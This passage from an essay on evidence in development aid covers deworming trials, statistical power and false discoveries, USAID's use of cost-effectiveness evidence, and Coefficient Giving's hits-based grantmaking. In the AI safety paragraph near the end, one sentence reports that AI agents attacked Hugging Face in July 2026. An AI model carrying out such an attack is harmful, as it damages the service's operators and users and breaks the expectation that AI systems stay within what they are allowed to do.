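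That same year GiveWell removed deworming charities from its list of top charities, which it now reserved for programmes with a high likelihood of substantial impact. It could still make grants to them from its other funds. This division makes sense, because a donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone should choose nets over deworming, while one who cares only about the average result may reasonably choose deworming.

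Moss wrote in June 2026 that the "Worm Wars", the dispute over the deworming evidence, were still raging after 23 years. Deworming is a poor example of donors funding health only because they can prove that it works, since its strongest supporters accept that the proof is weak. The better criticism is that donors considered deworming because it had a long record of measurement, and never considered other long shots with similar odds.

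### Are other trials as fragile?

Miguel and Kremer's study drew unusual scrutiny because it was famous and they shared the data. In *Channeling Fisher* (2019), the economist Alwyn Young rechecked 53 experimental papers from the journals of the American Economic Association, using a method that R. A. Fisher proposed in 1935. A computer repeats a study's random assignment thousands of times, each time assuming that the programme did nothing, and records the "effect" that appears by chance. If chance often produces an effect as large as the published one, the published one isn't significant. In the average paper, this test found 13 to 22 per cent fewer significant results than the paper's own methods. When Young tested all the effects in a table together, he found 33 to 49 per cent fewer.

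Blattman (2015), responding to an earlier draft, thought the whole argument gave too much weight to arbitrary thresholds. He also objected that if a result from one place says little about others, many small trials in different places are probably better than a few large ones. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose true effects vary between places with a standard deviation of 0.10. One big trial with a standard error of 0.05 estimates the overall average with a typical error of

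√(0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11

Four trials in four places, each a quarter of the size, have standard errors of 0.10, and their average has a typical error of

√((0.10² + 0.10²) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.07

This works only if journals publish all four. If they publish only the significant ones, small trials mislead badly. A programme with a true effect of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.10 needs an estimate of about 0.20 to count as significant, so every favourable published result is at least about double the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) examines more than 20,000 medical trials and finds that their power, the chance of detecting a real effect, is often quite low. Usually, the low-powered trials had enough patients to detect the effect researchers hoped for, but the treatments did less good than that. The article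 proposes shrinking published estimates towards zero, as GiveWell did with deworming.

The share of significant findings that are false depends on statistical power and on how many of the tested ideas work. Suppose economists test 1,000 programmes, of which 800 do nothing and 200 work. At the usual threshold, about 5 per cent of the 800, or 40, look successful by chance. With 30 per cent power, 60 of the 200 that work also produce significant results. That makes 100 significant results, of which 40 are false.

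Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, analysed results from leading economics journals, excluding those with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 10. In his preferred model, about 41 per cent of the significant results, and 65 per cent of those that only just pass the usual threshold of 1.96, are probably false. Lang calculated that a reader who wants only a 5 per cent chance that a programme does nothing should look for a t-statistic of 5.48. His sample includes natural experiments as well as trials, and these figures depend on his model of the true effects, which nobody observes directly.

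*Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) seems to point the other way. It covers 684 articles in top economics journals from 2015 to 2018, including 145 with trials, and estimates how much statistical power researchers would gain by doubling their samples. The gain is 7.2 percentage points for trials and 17.3 for other designs. It concludes that funders should pay for more trials, not fewer and larger ones. But doubling the sample also adds little power when a programme has no effect. In the example with 1,000 programmes, it would raise power from 30 to about 53 per cent for the 200 that work and do nothing for the other 800, an average gain of under 5 points. A small average gain can therefore mean that trials are already large enough or that many of them test things that don't work.

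*(In)Credible Development RCTs* (Chai, Lang and Zhong, November 2026) examines false discoveries and low statistical power in development trials in particular, and proposes a solution. To increase power, McKenzie's *Designing and Analyzing Powerful Experiments* recommends getting more people to take up the programme, losing fewer of them before the final survey, and measuring outcomes better, as well as using larger samples.

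Even the favourable estimate of deworming's effect on weight, with a t-statistic of about 2.4, falls short of Lang's demanding threshold of 5.48. But that threshold applies to a typical finding, and a claim that was already likely needs less evidence. Doctors know that the pills kill most worms and that heavy infections make children ill, so a small gain in weight was likely before anyone pooled the trials. A 13 per cent rise in pay twenty years later was not likely beforehand, so it needs much stronger evidence.

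## How much money did trials steer, and what did they return?

Both sides of the deworming dispute assumed that a convincing trial would move donors' money. Critics who blame trials and rankings for a bias towards measurable programmes assume the same. Some of the sums are on record, which allows a rough check of how much money moved.

### The sums involved

*Donors Weren’t Spending a Lot on Evidence*, by David Gentili, Markus Goldstein and Michelle Rao for the Center for Global Development, estimates that nine major donors spent less than 0.6 per cent of their disbursements between 2010 and 2025 on producing evidence, according to Devpolicy Blog. Trials had a far larger place in research, where about a fifth of development economics papers included one. The evidence is therefore stronger for the complaint that researchers study what they can randomize than for the idea that trials used up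 the aid budget.

A trial can still steer much more money than it costs. In three cases there is a figure for money that somebody moved on the strength of evidence about results:

| Money steered | Amount | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's grants in 2024 | $397 million | about 0.2% of the main donors' aid that year |
| USAID spending that its chief economist's office moved, 2022–25 | $1.7 billion | at most about 2.5% of USAID's spending in that time |
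| Private grants to 80 programmes after the American cuts of 2025 | over $110 million | under 1% of the cut |

The percentages are rough. The first uses aid of about $212 billion in 2024, derived from Devpolicy Blog's figures for the decline in 2025. The second assumes that USAID spent at least $30 billion a year. The third uses Kenny and Collinson's (2026) estimate in *U.S. Foreign Assistance* that the cancellations removed about $13 billion.

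The 80 programmes were listed by a USAID team that had specialised in finding cost-effective projects. Some of its members had already lost their jobs when they drew up the list, according to Castanet's *Private donors gave more than $125M to keep foreign aid programs going*. Donors had funded every programme on it by September 2025, though generally not at the level USAID had. GiveWell gave an extra $34 million in response to the cuts, of which $1.9 million went to a programme on the list. A San Francisco couple who had only vague plans to donate gave more than $1 million. A trusted list can evidently bring in new money quickly, but the amount raised was a very small part of what governments had withdrawn.

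These figures exclude any influence that didn't pass through a grant. *Who Connects Global Aid* (2025) maps more than 10 million aid transactions and finds that governments and multilateral bodies dominate the volume, but that a few much smaller organisations, including J-PAL and the Hewlett Foundation, are unusually central in linking the others. These connections don't prove that they changed what others fund, but a network like J-PAL's probably had some effect beyond its own budget.

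Even so, the sums are too small for trials to have shifted aid as a whole away from courts and ministries. If aid favours what officials can count, the annual reports and political pressures that Natsios described are more likely causes. British aid is evaluated unusually often. Civil Service World's *UK aid is ten times more scrutinised than other government spending* bases its comparison on the number of evaluations for each pound spent. The Center for Global Development counted 1,641 evaluations in the British government's registry, 205 of them from DFID and the ministry that absorbed it, though the registry may over-represent the two. About 70 per cent of DFID's were impact evaluations, roughly the same share as in the rest of government, so aid differed more in how often officials evaluated it than in how they did so.

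### An economist inside USAID

Dean Karlan, the founder of Innovations for Poverty Action, became USAID's first chief economist in November 2022. He had a staff of about 30, according to Conversable Economist, and resigned in February 2025. By its own count, his office helped move $1.7 billion towards programmes that were more effective or had strong evaluations. Nobody seems to have estimated how much better off the recipients were as a result.

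In Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid*, Karlan described his office as a consulting unit. Congress decided how much USAID would spend on each sector and directed money to particular countries. Someone told him that these instructions, known as earmarks, covered 150 to 170 per cent of the agency's funds, which is possible because one dollar can satisfy two earmarks. For example, a trial of a teaching method could count towards both the money for education and the money for research on innovations. Karlan's staff could help once a USAID officer abroad learned that she had, say, $80 million to spend on schools in her country. They also advised on the cost-effectiveness of any award above $100 million before the agency's leadership approved it.

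Karlan told colleagues that he hadn't come to choose between health, education and food. USAID could therefore use trial evidence to move money from a weak school programme to a strong one, but hardly from courts to bed nets. If the United States spent too little on courts, Congress made that choice, though legislators may also prefer results they can count.

Within each sector, Karlan faced a habit of splitting money among every idea. Ten people would each propose something for refugees, such as water, savings accounts or job training, and agree to do a little of each. Evaluations of such mixtures often found no observable effect after five years. Karlan asked staff to compare each idea with giving people cash, which one meta-analysis covered with 115 studies. Because cash does little for learning, he used a different benchmark for schools, naming two teaching methods that had repeatedly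 raised marks at modest cost.

The hardest conversations were about how much to give each person. If 2 million people qualify for food and the budget covers full rations for 250,000, half rations would reach 500,000. Staff objected that half a ration wasn't enough, and Karlan asked how many people they were willing to leave with nothing. A trial could measure how much worse people do on half a ration, but it can't determine how many people to leave with nothing.

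Karlan accepts that donors invest too little in governance, but he says that knowing institutions matter doesn't tell an official which programme improves them, and that every country needs its own design. That is a reasonable answer from an adviser, but it gives a governance officer much less help than an education officer gets. Even so, governance was one of USAID's three largest categories in the 2022 financial year, alongside health and humanitarian relief, at $10 billion to $12 billion each. Much of the governance money probably went to Ukraine's government as budget support after the Russian invasion, a decision that had little to do with evidence.

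A rule for scoring projects can introduce measurability bias even when nobody intends it. One proposal from the Center for Global Development would compare donors' projects with lists of approaches that research has found to be highly effective. Some project documents don't give enough detail for this. The proposal says reviewers could leave those projects out, or assume that a project which doesn't mention a proven approach probably isn't using one. Leaving them out would at least avoid marking them as failures. Under the second rule, a patient effort to reform a ministry would score the same as a bad training course. The proposal acknowledges that evidence-based approaches have an inherent measurability bias.

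### What officials do with a result

Findings steer money only if someone acts on them. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up with 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their letters and messages to residents. The cities had adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases. This setting should be close to the best case for adoption, because each city had results from its own residents and the changes were cheap.

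The best predictor of whether a city adopted a letter after a trial was whether it had already been sending that letter before. Cities adopted the improved version of an existing letter about 67 per cent of the time, but adopted a new letter only about 12 per cent of the time. An office that already sends a tax reminder only has to change the wording, while a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it after the researchers leave. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which versions cities kept.

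Jonas Hjort and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. In one experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The officials valued large studies more than small ones but made no distinction between studies from rich and poor countries, so they considered chance error but not whether a result would carry over to Brazil.

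Both studies concern cheap changes to letters. Ministries are probably no quicker to close a programme that employs people and has a minister's name on it. The charity CARE complains in *A new rule for global development* that programmes tend to keep their funding "simply because they're already funded". 3ie, an organisation that funds and reviews impact evaluations, now argues that the main problem in many sectors is that institutions aren't set up to learn from evidence, rather than that evidence is missing.

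Officials' own accounts probably can't settle whether they use evidence. Managers in Australia's aid programme reported using 45 of 46 evaluations, according to Devpolicy Blog. The same review found that managers' opinions of an evaluation's quality were more closely related to how much they had used it than to an independent assessment of it. Another review rated only 8 of 20 evaluation plans adequate.

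If officials ignore most findings, trials can't have distorted or improved their budgets much. Defenders therefore need to show that the few findings that spread do enough good to justify the cost of the other trials.

### Counting the return

Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund inside USAID, is the best-known attempt to do so. It offered small grants to try out ideas, larger ones to test them, and the largest to spread those that had done well. Michael Kremer, who helped found DIV, estimated the return on its early grants with three colleagues, including Sasha Gallant, who later helped lead the search for the 80 programmes. Global Challenges' *Evidence-based policymaking in a time of shrinking aid budgets* gives their estimate as roughly $17 of social benefit for each dollar.

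Kremer and his colleagues didn't try to value every grant. They took the few innovations that had reached many people and whose benefits they could express in money, and divided those benefits by the cost of the whole early portfolio, including the failures. An invented fund shows how this works. It makes 40 grants of $500,000, and four of them lead to benefits worth $340 million in total:

$340 million ÷ (40 × $500,000) = 17

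The estimate assigns no benefits to the other 36 grants, so the true return should be higher if any of them did some good. But if one of the four produced half the benefits and would have spread without the fund's help, the return falls to 8.5. The estimate therefore depends on a few successes and on how much credit the fund deserves for them. The authors also had a stake in the result.

The calculation is conservative for the fund as a whole and less reliable for comparing grants. An innovation that made elections cleaner would count for less than one that sold reading glasses, unless somebody could put a price on cleaner elections. A manager who used the same method to choose the next grants would come to favour innovations whose benefits are easier to price.

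DIV also made failures less of a political problem for USAID, because it mostly tested other organisations' ideas rather than USAID's own programmes. At Karlan's first briefing with Congress, someone asked why USAID didn't show more of its failures, and he wondered whether Congress would promise not to punish them. Karlan told Statecraft that a lot of what USAID did shouldn't get a highly rigorous impact evaluation. Once trials have shown that a medicine works, an agency delivering it needs an audit to check that it reaches patients.

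His article *The Why and How of Foreign Aid* (2026) turns this into a rule for spending on research. Agencies often set aside a fixed share of a programme's cost for evaluating it. Karlan thinks they should look at how much future spending the result could influence and how little anyone knows already. Suppose cash does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a new training scheme is equally likely to do 2 units or none. Without a trial the two look equal, at an average of 1. If a trial would reveal the truth, a ministry could choose training when it works and cash when it doesn't, for an average of

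(2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5

If a trial makes future spending 50% more effective, then on $100 million of spending it is worth as much as another $50 million of cash. On $2 million it is worth $1 million, which may not cover the cost of the trial. If the minister will fund training whatever the result, the trial adds nothing.

By this rule, nobody can tell from the 0.6 per cent alone whether donors spend too little on evidence. Karlan thinks the returns can be large, and cites a World Bank estimate that spending under 1 per cent of a project's costs on research design and data systems can raise its impact by more than 50 per cent. On a $100 million project, $1 million would then add the same impact as another $50 million of ordinary spending. Such a gain seems too large to expect in general, because managers who welcome researchers may run better projects anyway.

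### Trials the size of a district

Critics such as Pritchett and Moss say that trials can't address how states and economies work. Some trials have come closer by randomizing whole areas instead of individuals.

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh was switching to cards linked to recipients' fingerprints to pay certain pensions and wages under a rural employment scheme, partly to stop officials from pocketing the money. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar persuaded the state to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people. Payments became quicker and more predictable, and the amount lost between the treasury and the workers fell by about 40 per cent, with no rise in government spending. These results came from the reform as the government carried it out, with only about half of payments moved to the new system after two years,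 whereas the Kenyan contract-teacher programme stopped working when the ministry ran it.

A second study of the same reform found that poor households' earnings rose by 14 per cent, with about 86 per cent of the gain coming from outside the employment scheme. Workers who could count on being paid by the state could refuse low offers, and private employers raised wages. A trial that gave cards to only some workers in each village would have missed most of this gain, much as Miguel and Kremer thought earlier deworming trials had missed the benefit to classmates.

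This is good evidence that researchers can use trials to study state capability, though paying people the right sum on time is among the easier state tasks to measure. The state government had also chosen the reform before the researchers arrived. A trial can't explain why only some governments want to pay their workers honestly.

Dennis Egger and colleagues used a similar design in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in villages chosen at random from 653. The money equalled more than 15 per cent of local output in the places that received it. Recipients spent much of it nearby, so shopkeepers and labourers earned more and spent more themselves. The researchers estimated that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50. Prices hardly rose, which suggests that local businesses had room to sell more. Households that received nothing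 also gained substantially.

The money came from abroad, whereas a national scheme funded by taxes would reduce other people's spending. A single boost to spending also differs from the sustained rise in productivity that made Korea rich. But Egger and colleagues measured effects on the local economy, not just on the people a charity served.

Trial evidence has occasionally changed policy for a whole country. Karlan gives the example of Indonesia, which replaced rice deliveries with electronic vouchers for almost 19 million households after research that Australia funded from 2012. The Australian aid programme now commits to rigorous impact evaluation for only a small number of large projects, and none of the results appears to be public.

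### Did proof protect USAID?

Moss doubts that more studies would have saved USAID. He would rather pay for interviews with its former champions in Congress to find out why they gave up. But in his book *Oil to Cash*, he used trials of cash transfers to argue that governments with new oil revenue should pay some of it directly to citizens.

Karlan largely agrees with him about the politics. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which led the cuts, was supposed to review aid for 90 days. By Karlan's account, it collected no information on whether any award was achieving its purpose. It reported only the spending it had stopped. Ending a $100 million programme produces a net gain of $90 million if the programme does $10 million of good, but a net loss of $200 million if it does $300 million of good. DOGE would have recorded a saving of $100 million in either case. Measurability bias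 worked against aid here, because a programme's cost is easy to look up and its benefits take years to establish.

Karlan would still like a future agency to use more evidence, so that charges of ineffectiveness have less force. He doubts that this would protect it, since the officials attacking USAID often called programmes wasteful because they disliked their purpose. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Future of International Aid*, the journalist Nicholas Kristof partly blamed aid's supporters. He told Karlan that the administration had picked USAID as its first target because it expected the public to approve, which suggested that people like himself and Karlan had failed to make the case for aid.

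*Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR* (2026), by Charles Kenny of the Center for Global Development, is more hopeful, arguing that good data on outcomes is a powerful tool for justifying aid and sustaining it. PEPFAR, the HIV programme, lost money and staff but survived, while whole sectors of American aid effectively shut down. But PEPFAR had also long had support from both parties, so it is unclear how much the data contributed. The State Department has also used data to defend the cuts, citing a count of 20.6 million people supported as a sign that they did no lasting harm. Health Policy Watch's *Researchers dispute US government's upbeat data about PEPFAR's impact on HIV* reports researchers' objections.

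Congress has since budgeted for foreign aid at much of its 2024 scale and breadth, according to Kenny and Collinson. That counts against Moss's suspicion that support in Congress barely existed. Legislators kept voting for the money but could not save the agency. Karlan says their only ways to stop the administration were to complain or go to court.

The Atlantic Council's *Making aid work in the new geopolitical era* builds on work by the economist Stefan Dercon. It treats the years from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s, when donors talked most about poverty and measurable outcomes, as an exception. Before then, aid mainly served alliances and strategic interests, and it is returning to that role. On this account, trials spread while governments in rich countries broadly agreed on aid's purpose, but they did not cause that agreement. A study can show which of two school programmes teaches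 more children to read, but that finding is of little use to a government that no longer considers their reading its concern.

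## What happens when a funder sets out to back what cannot be measured?

Unlike an aid agency, a private foundation with a rich living donor answers to almost nobody, so it can fund work whose results cannot be measured. One of the largest in the United States decided to do this.

Coefficient Giving began in 2011 as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. They wanted to look beyond causes that already had a lot of evidence. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which has been an independent organisation since June 2017 and took its current name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed over $1 billion in 2025, and Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it is on track to give $2 billion this year.

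### The argument for expecting to fail

Holden Karnofsky, who moved from GiveWell to run Open Philanthropy, explained the approach in *Hits-based Giving*, a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and one with a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a donor who wants to do the most good has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles the riskier grant, with a few enormous successes making up for many failures.

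He thought private donors were well placed to take such risks because they don't need profits or wide public approval and can wait decades for a result. He also compared giving with venture capital. At a research event that Open Philanthropy (2017) held in New York, he described making ten big bets, of which nine "fail miserably and even comically" and the tenth makes up for the rest.

Karnofsky's main evidence is a set of historical cases. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farm yields in poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick, an American heiress, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on long-term efforts to change how American lawyers think, with no way of predicting whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and took no position on whether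 the effects were good.

It is easy to find three successes in hindsight, as Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote. He replies that each of these donors would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. That limits how many donors a sceptic has to check, but each donor may have paid for many other projects, and he doesn't count those projects.

The size of the best cases supports his argument more strongly. He quotes Wikipedia, which credits the Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. If Rockefeller's money deserves 1 per cent of the credit, it saved 10 million lives. Alexander Berger, the present chief executive, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. Saving 10 million lives at that price would cost $50 billion, so this one success would make up for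 50,000 failed grants of $1 million. The conclusion would hold even if many failures went unrecorded, but it depends on the 1 per cent, which nobody has measured.

Karnofsky then asked which rules of good giving would have ruled out grants like these, and dropped them:

| Habit he rejects | His reason |
|---|---|
| Demanding strong evidence | Evidence takes money to gather, so an idea that has it is rarely neglected |
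| Seeking a high chance of success | The chance is seldom high without strong evidence |
| Deferring to experts or conventional wisdom | Changing expert opinion may itself be the hit |
| Avoiding controversy | Well-organised opposition is often why a cause lacks money |
| Expecting to justify each grant fully in writing | Staff would avoid ideas that are hard to explain |
| Putting great weight on avoiding conflicts of interest | The people who best understand an idea are often friends of the staff |

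Karnofsky still expected staff to ask how many people a problem affects, how little money it already gets and whether more money would help. He wanted them to know a field deeply, consider the best and worst plausible outcomes, and give capable people money with few conditions. He also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because committees tend to choose defensible options and rarely extraordinary ones.

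### Twenty grants

Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $1 million, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing $100 million in benefits. The portfolio's expected value is

20 × 0.05 × $100 million = $100 million

A proven programme that returns 3 to 1 would turn the same $20 million into $60 million. The long shots are clearly the better choice, yet the chance that all 20 fail is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

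A funder doing everything right would therefore have nothing to show for its money more than a third of the time. The next table compares this funder with others whose grants are less likely to succeed.

| Chance that each grant succeeds | Expected benefit | No successes | One success | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 million | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 3% | $60 million | 54% | 34% | 12% |
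| 1% | $20 million | 82% | 17% | 2% |

The strategy in the bottom row only breaks even on average, which is far worse than the proven programme. But its chance of producing no successes is only about 2.3 times that of the good strategy in the top row. If a trustee thought the two equally likely and then watched 20 grants fail, she should still put the chance that she had the good one at 30 per cent. A single success is equally weak evidence of a funder's good judgement, because it is only about 2.3 times as likely under the good strategy.

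More grants would help. A funder whose grants each had a 5 per cent chance of success would need to make 59 to bring the chance of every grant failing below 5 per cent. If it made 20 a year and each took ten years to show results, it would wait about 13 years for all the results. Even then, a funder with a 1 per cent chance per grant would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one success from 59 grants.

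This defence is weaker for a very large funder. Longterm Wiki, a site that copies grant records, lists 2,625 grants by Coefficient Giving. If each had a 5 per cent chance of success, about 131 should succeed, and bad luck could hardly explain only a handful of successes. But that assumes the grants succeed or fail independently. If the 20 grants in the example all depended on the same event, their expected value would still be $100 million, but the chance of getting nothing would rise from 36 to 95 per cent.

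### Forty grants on interest rates

Open Philanthropy's grants on American economic policy nearly form a set that succeeds or fails together. It thought officials worried too much about inflation and too little about unemployment, and it paid for advocacy to change that. Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Policy* page lists 40 grants worth over $26 million between 2014 and early 2021.

Some of the money went to Fed Up, a campaign that pressed the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, for looser monetary policy. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1 million and up to $1 million more in matching funds. Its *Center for Popular Democracy Fed Up Campaign 2016* (2016) described the grant as relatively unlikely to affect policy but likely to bring very large benefits if it did.

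Coefficient Giving had to decide on renewals long before it could know whether policy had changed. In a later account of how it checks on grants, it said it had renewed because of the campaign's record. The campaign had built partnerships in all 12 cities with a regional Federal Reserve bank, met 10 of the 12 regional presidents and attracted press coverage. These are proxies much like the ones DFID reported. They are useful evidence that the campaign was working hard, but not that it changed interest rates.

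By 2018 the labour market had improved, and the funder had become less sure which policy was right. The grant text copied in Longterm Wiki's *Center for Popular Democracy* proposed supporting the campaign through the next recession, partly because that would be a better time to judge its impact. The recession came in 2020, the government spent heavily, and the economy recovered quickly. The funder then wound the programme down, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. Inflation soon rose to its highest level in decades.

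Hauke Hillebrandt, who had earlier urged donors to fund growth research, argued in *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy* (2022) that the 2021 grants had pushed policy too far. Commenters replied that he should judge the whole programme, since the case for looser policy was much stronger in the slow recovery after 2008. Hillebrandt largely agreed. He had a vague sense that the programme had done good until 2021 and probably did good overall. He also said he hadn't analysed the grants' effectiveness in depth and their effect on the economy was likely small. His evidence of the grants' influence included a Twitter exchange in which a grantee's chief executive persuaded Jason Furman, a former adviser to Barack Obama, to soften his view.

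So even after a recession, a recovery and a burst of inflation, it was unclear whether the $26 million had been well spent. Hillebrandt thought a more careful funder could have seen the inflation coming, and cited a 2021 paper that estimated a 32 per cent chance of inflation above 6 per cent in 2022. But someone who believed that estimate would still have thought such inflation less likely than not. Hillebrandt admitted that he might be picking out the few people who turned out to be right.

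A better criticism concerns how the funder chose a side. Karnofsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that he hadn't tried to master macroeconomics himself. He had backed experts whose position fitted a concern for everyone's welfare, and suspected that the Federal Reserve's fear of inflation partly reflected its professional incentives. One commenter replied that economists who fear inflation would also say they care about everybody, so Karnofsky may have mistaken a technical disagreement for a moral one. Another defended him, saying that nobody can investigate every dispute and that clues about experts' motives carry some information. That is true, but relying on such clues falls short of the deep understanding that Karnofsky's own essay recommends.

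### Putting a number on growth

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had long thought economic growth central to reducing extreme poverty but doubted that a donor could find concrete ways to help, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. It changed its mind after making some exploratory grants. It launched a programme on growth in poor countries with the Livelihood Impact Fund and committed at least $40 million over the first three years, according to *Introducing the New Leader of Our Economic Growth in LMICs Program*. The leader is Justin Sandefur, who worked with Pritchett on how poorly trial results can apply in other settings. Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth* page says governments that want faster growth often lack technical staff and short-term money.

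This is a small bet, about $13 million a year from an organisation that gives over $1 billion. A separate Abundance and Growth Fund began in 2025 with $120 million for economic growth and scientific and technological progress. One of its grants gave $1.1 million over two years to Convergent Research, which sets up organisations that each pursue one large technical goal.

Open Philanthropy doesn't require a measured return from such work, but it does estimate one. Its *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) gives the bar for health and wellbeing grants as about 2,000, meaning that a dollar spent should do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar is worth more to a poorer person, and if its value is inversely proportional to income, a dollar for someone on $1,000 a year counts as $50.

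Here is how an invented growth grant would fare. A $1 million grant pays economists to advise a country of 10 million people who live on about $1,000 a year. It has to produce $2 billion in the funder's units, or

$2 billion ÷ 50 = $40 million

in expected extra income. If good advice led to a reform that raised incomes by $40 a person for ten years, the gain would be $4 billion. The grant meets the bar if it has a 1 per cent chance of bringing the reform about, and fails if the chance is 0.5 per cent. Nobody can tell those two chances apart, which is also the trouble with Halstead and Hillebrandt's spreadsheet.

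Still, the method includes court reform and industrial policy in the comparison, whereas a cost-per-DALY table leaves them out. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, adds that staff never rely on the calculation alone and also weigh a grantee's leadership and track record. For some goals, such as making an engineered pandemic less likely, the funder finds formal calculation of each grant less useful, so staff set intermediate goals and rank the grants against one another.

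Such estimates are probably too high, even if staff are honest. Suppose every idea a funder considers has a 2 per cent chance of success, but staff underestimate that chance for a third of them, get it right for a third, and triple it for the rest. The funder picks 20 ideas from the last group because they look best. It expects a benefit of $120 million but gets $40 million on average, which is less than the proven programme's $60 million. The remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, as Karnofsky himself urged in 2011. In his essay on hits, he puts more weight on the best plausible case, which is where an enthusiast's guesses are likely to be least accurate.

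### What the funder counts as a hit

Coefficient Giving lists its successes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It says its grants to proven health programmes have saved over 100,000 lives. It supported late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine now in use. It was the earliest major funder of the American movement to allow more housing, and it began funding AI safety in 2015. It also says its work has improved the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, mostly by getting companies to change their suppliers' practices.

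The item about lives saved is the sort of thing GiveWell has always funded. R21's success was hard to predict but easy to measure, because a trial could show whether the vaccine worked. Measuring how much credit the funder deserves is harder. In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy called its role in that year's successes "sometimes modest", and in his letter, Berger gives more credit to Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a student and later joined his staff.

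In housing, the funder paid for Brian Hanlon, a volunteer, to leave his job at the US Forest Service and organise full time. Hanlon founded a group that helped pass a 2025 Californian law allowing apartment blocks near frequent public transport. Berger says the law could lead to hundreds of thousands more homes. The homes can eventually be counted, but the figure is still a projection, and the law had other supporters and might have passed anyway.

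AI safety is the nearest thing to a hit in Karnofsky's sense. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to what Berger calls a side project by some students, who ran a training programme for five people. The programme now trains around 100 people in each cohort and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Smith points out that when AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood Research, another grantee, to help analyse the breach. These examples show that a field exists and that a leading company found it useful. The number of alumni doesn't show how much safer AI systems are as a result, which is much harder to establish.

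Most of the regrets Berger reports are about waiting too long. He says the funder missed several early chances to work on lead poisoning and spent too slowly on technical AI safety in 2024. That spending more than tripled the next year, from $46 million to $157 million. The funder had backed work on pandemics before Covid-19, but the global response was still poor and most of the reforms it wanted haven't happened. In the same article, Berger mentions lessons from "bets that didn't succeed" but doesn't name any. If most big bets fail, a candid record should contain more failures than successes, and outsiders need to see the failures to estimate the odds of success.

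Berger also once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very speculative, but he now finds good ones in between. Work to reduce lead exposure is an example. Researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric in 2019, the food safety authority acted, and a later study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. Nobody could be sure that officials would act, but blood tests showed the result within a few years.

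### GiveWell moves a little way

Karnofsky said in a San Francisco talk published by Open Philanthropy (2017) that hits-based giving was in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy. The two funders have since moved closer together. Open Philanthropy still sent $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024, and GiveWell has joined it in funding work against lead and has recommended grants that no trial could evaluate. According to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *IRD Global*, one of these pays a health organisation to hire a chief operating officer, buy accounting and management software and reduce its deficit. A better-run organisation may well treat more patients, but nobody will be able to measure how many more it treated because of the software.

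GiveWell has also lowered its funding threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. It explained that it expected to have more money to give, so the change doesn't show whether it will accept weaker evidence.

### Who checks the judgement?

Karnofsky's comparison with venture capital doesn't hold after a run of failures, because an investor who keeps losing runs out of money, while a foundation with a patient donor can carry on. Coefficient Giving makes this point itself when it explains why philanthropic money doesn't flow to whoever uses it best.

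In 2011 Karnofsky argued that demanding checkable results gives charities a reason to be honest. Under the approach he adopted later, the main protection is trust in a few well-informed people. He promised to publish the main arguments for and against a grant, the assumptions behind it and how a reader might come to agree or disagree. Staff also had to tell the people making the decision about any personal ties and look for opposing views. But in August 2017 the organisation stopped writing publicly about its staff's relationships with the groups it funds, so an outsider who suspects that friendship influenced a grant has less to go on.

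Berger told Smith that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument that wouldn't win a majority vote, and he gave global health as an example. That is a good defence of paying for vaccines, but it works less well for the interest-rate campaign, because a change in monetary policy affects people who never agreed to the experiment.

A funder can test its judgement without waiting for a hit. Berger says his staff make and track predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve. If they give 200 outcomes a 10 per cent chance each, about 20 should happen. If only 5 do, the staff are overconfident, and the funder can learn this in a year or two. But a check this quick can only cover short-term outcomes. An officer might be excellent at forecasting whether a campaign will get its law passed and still be wrong about whether the law will help anyone.

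## Can quick local feedback replace outcome metrics?

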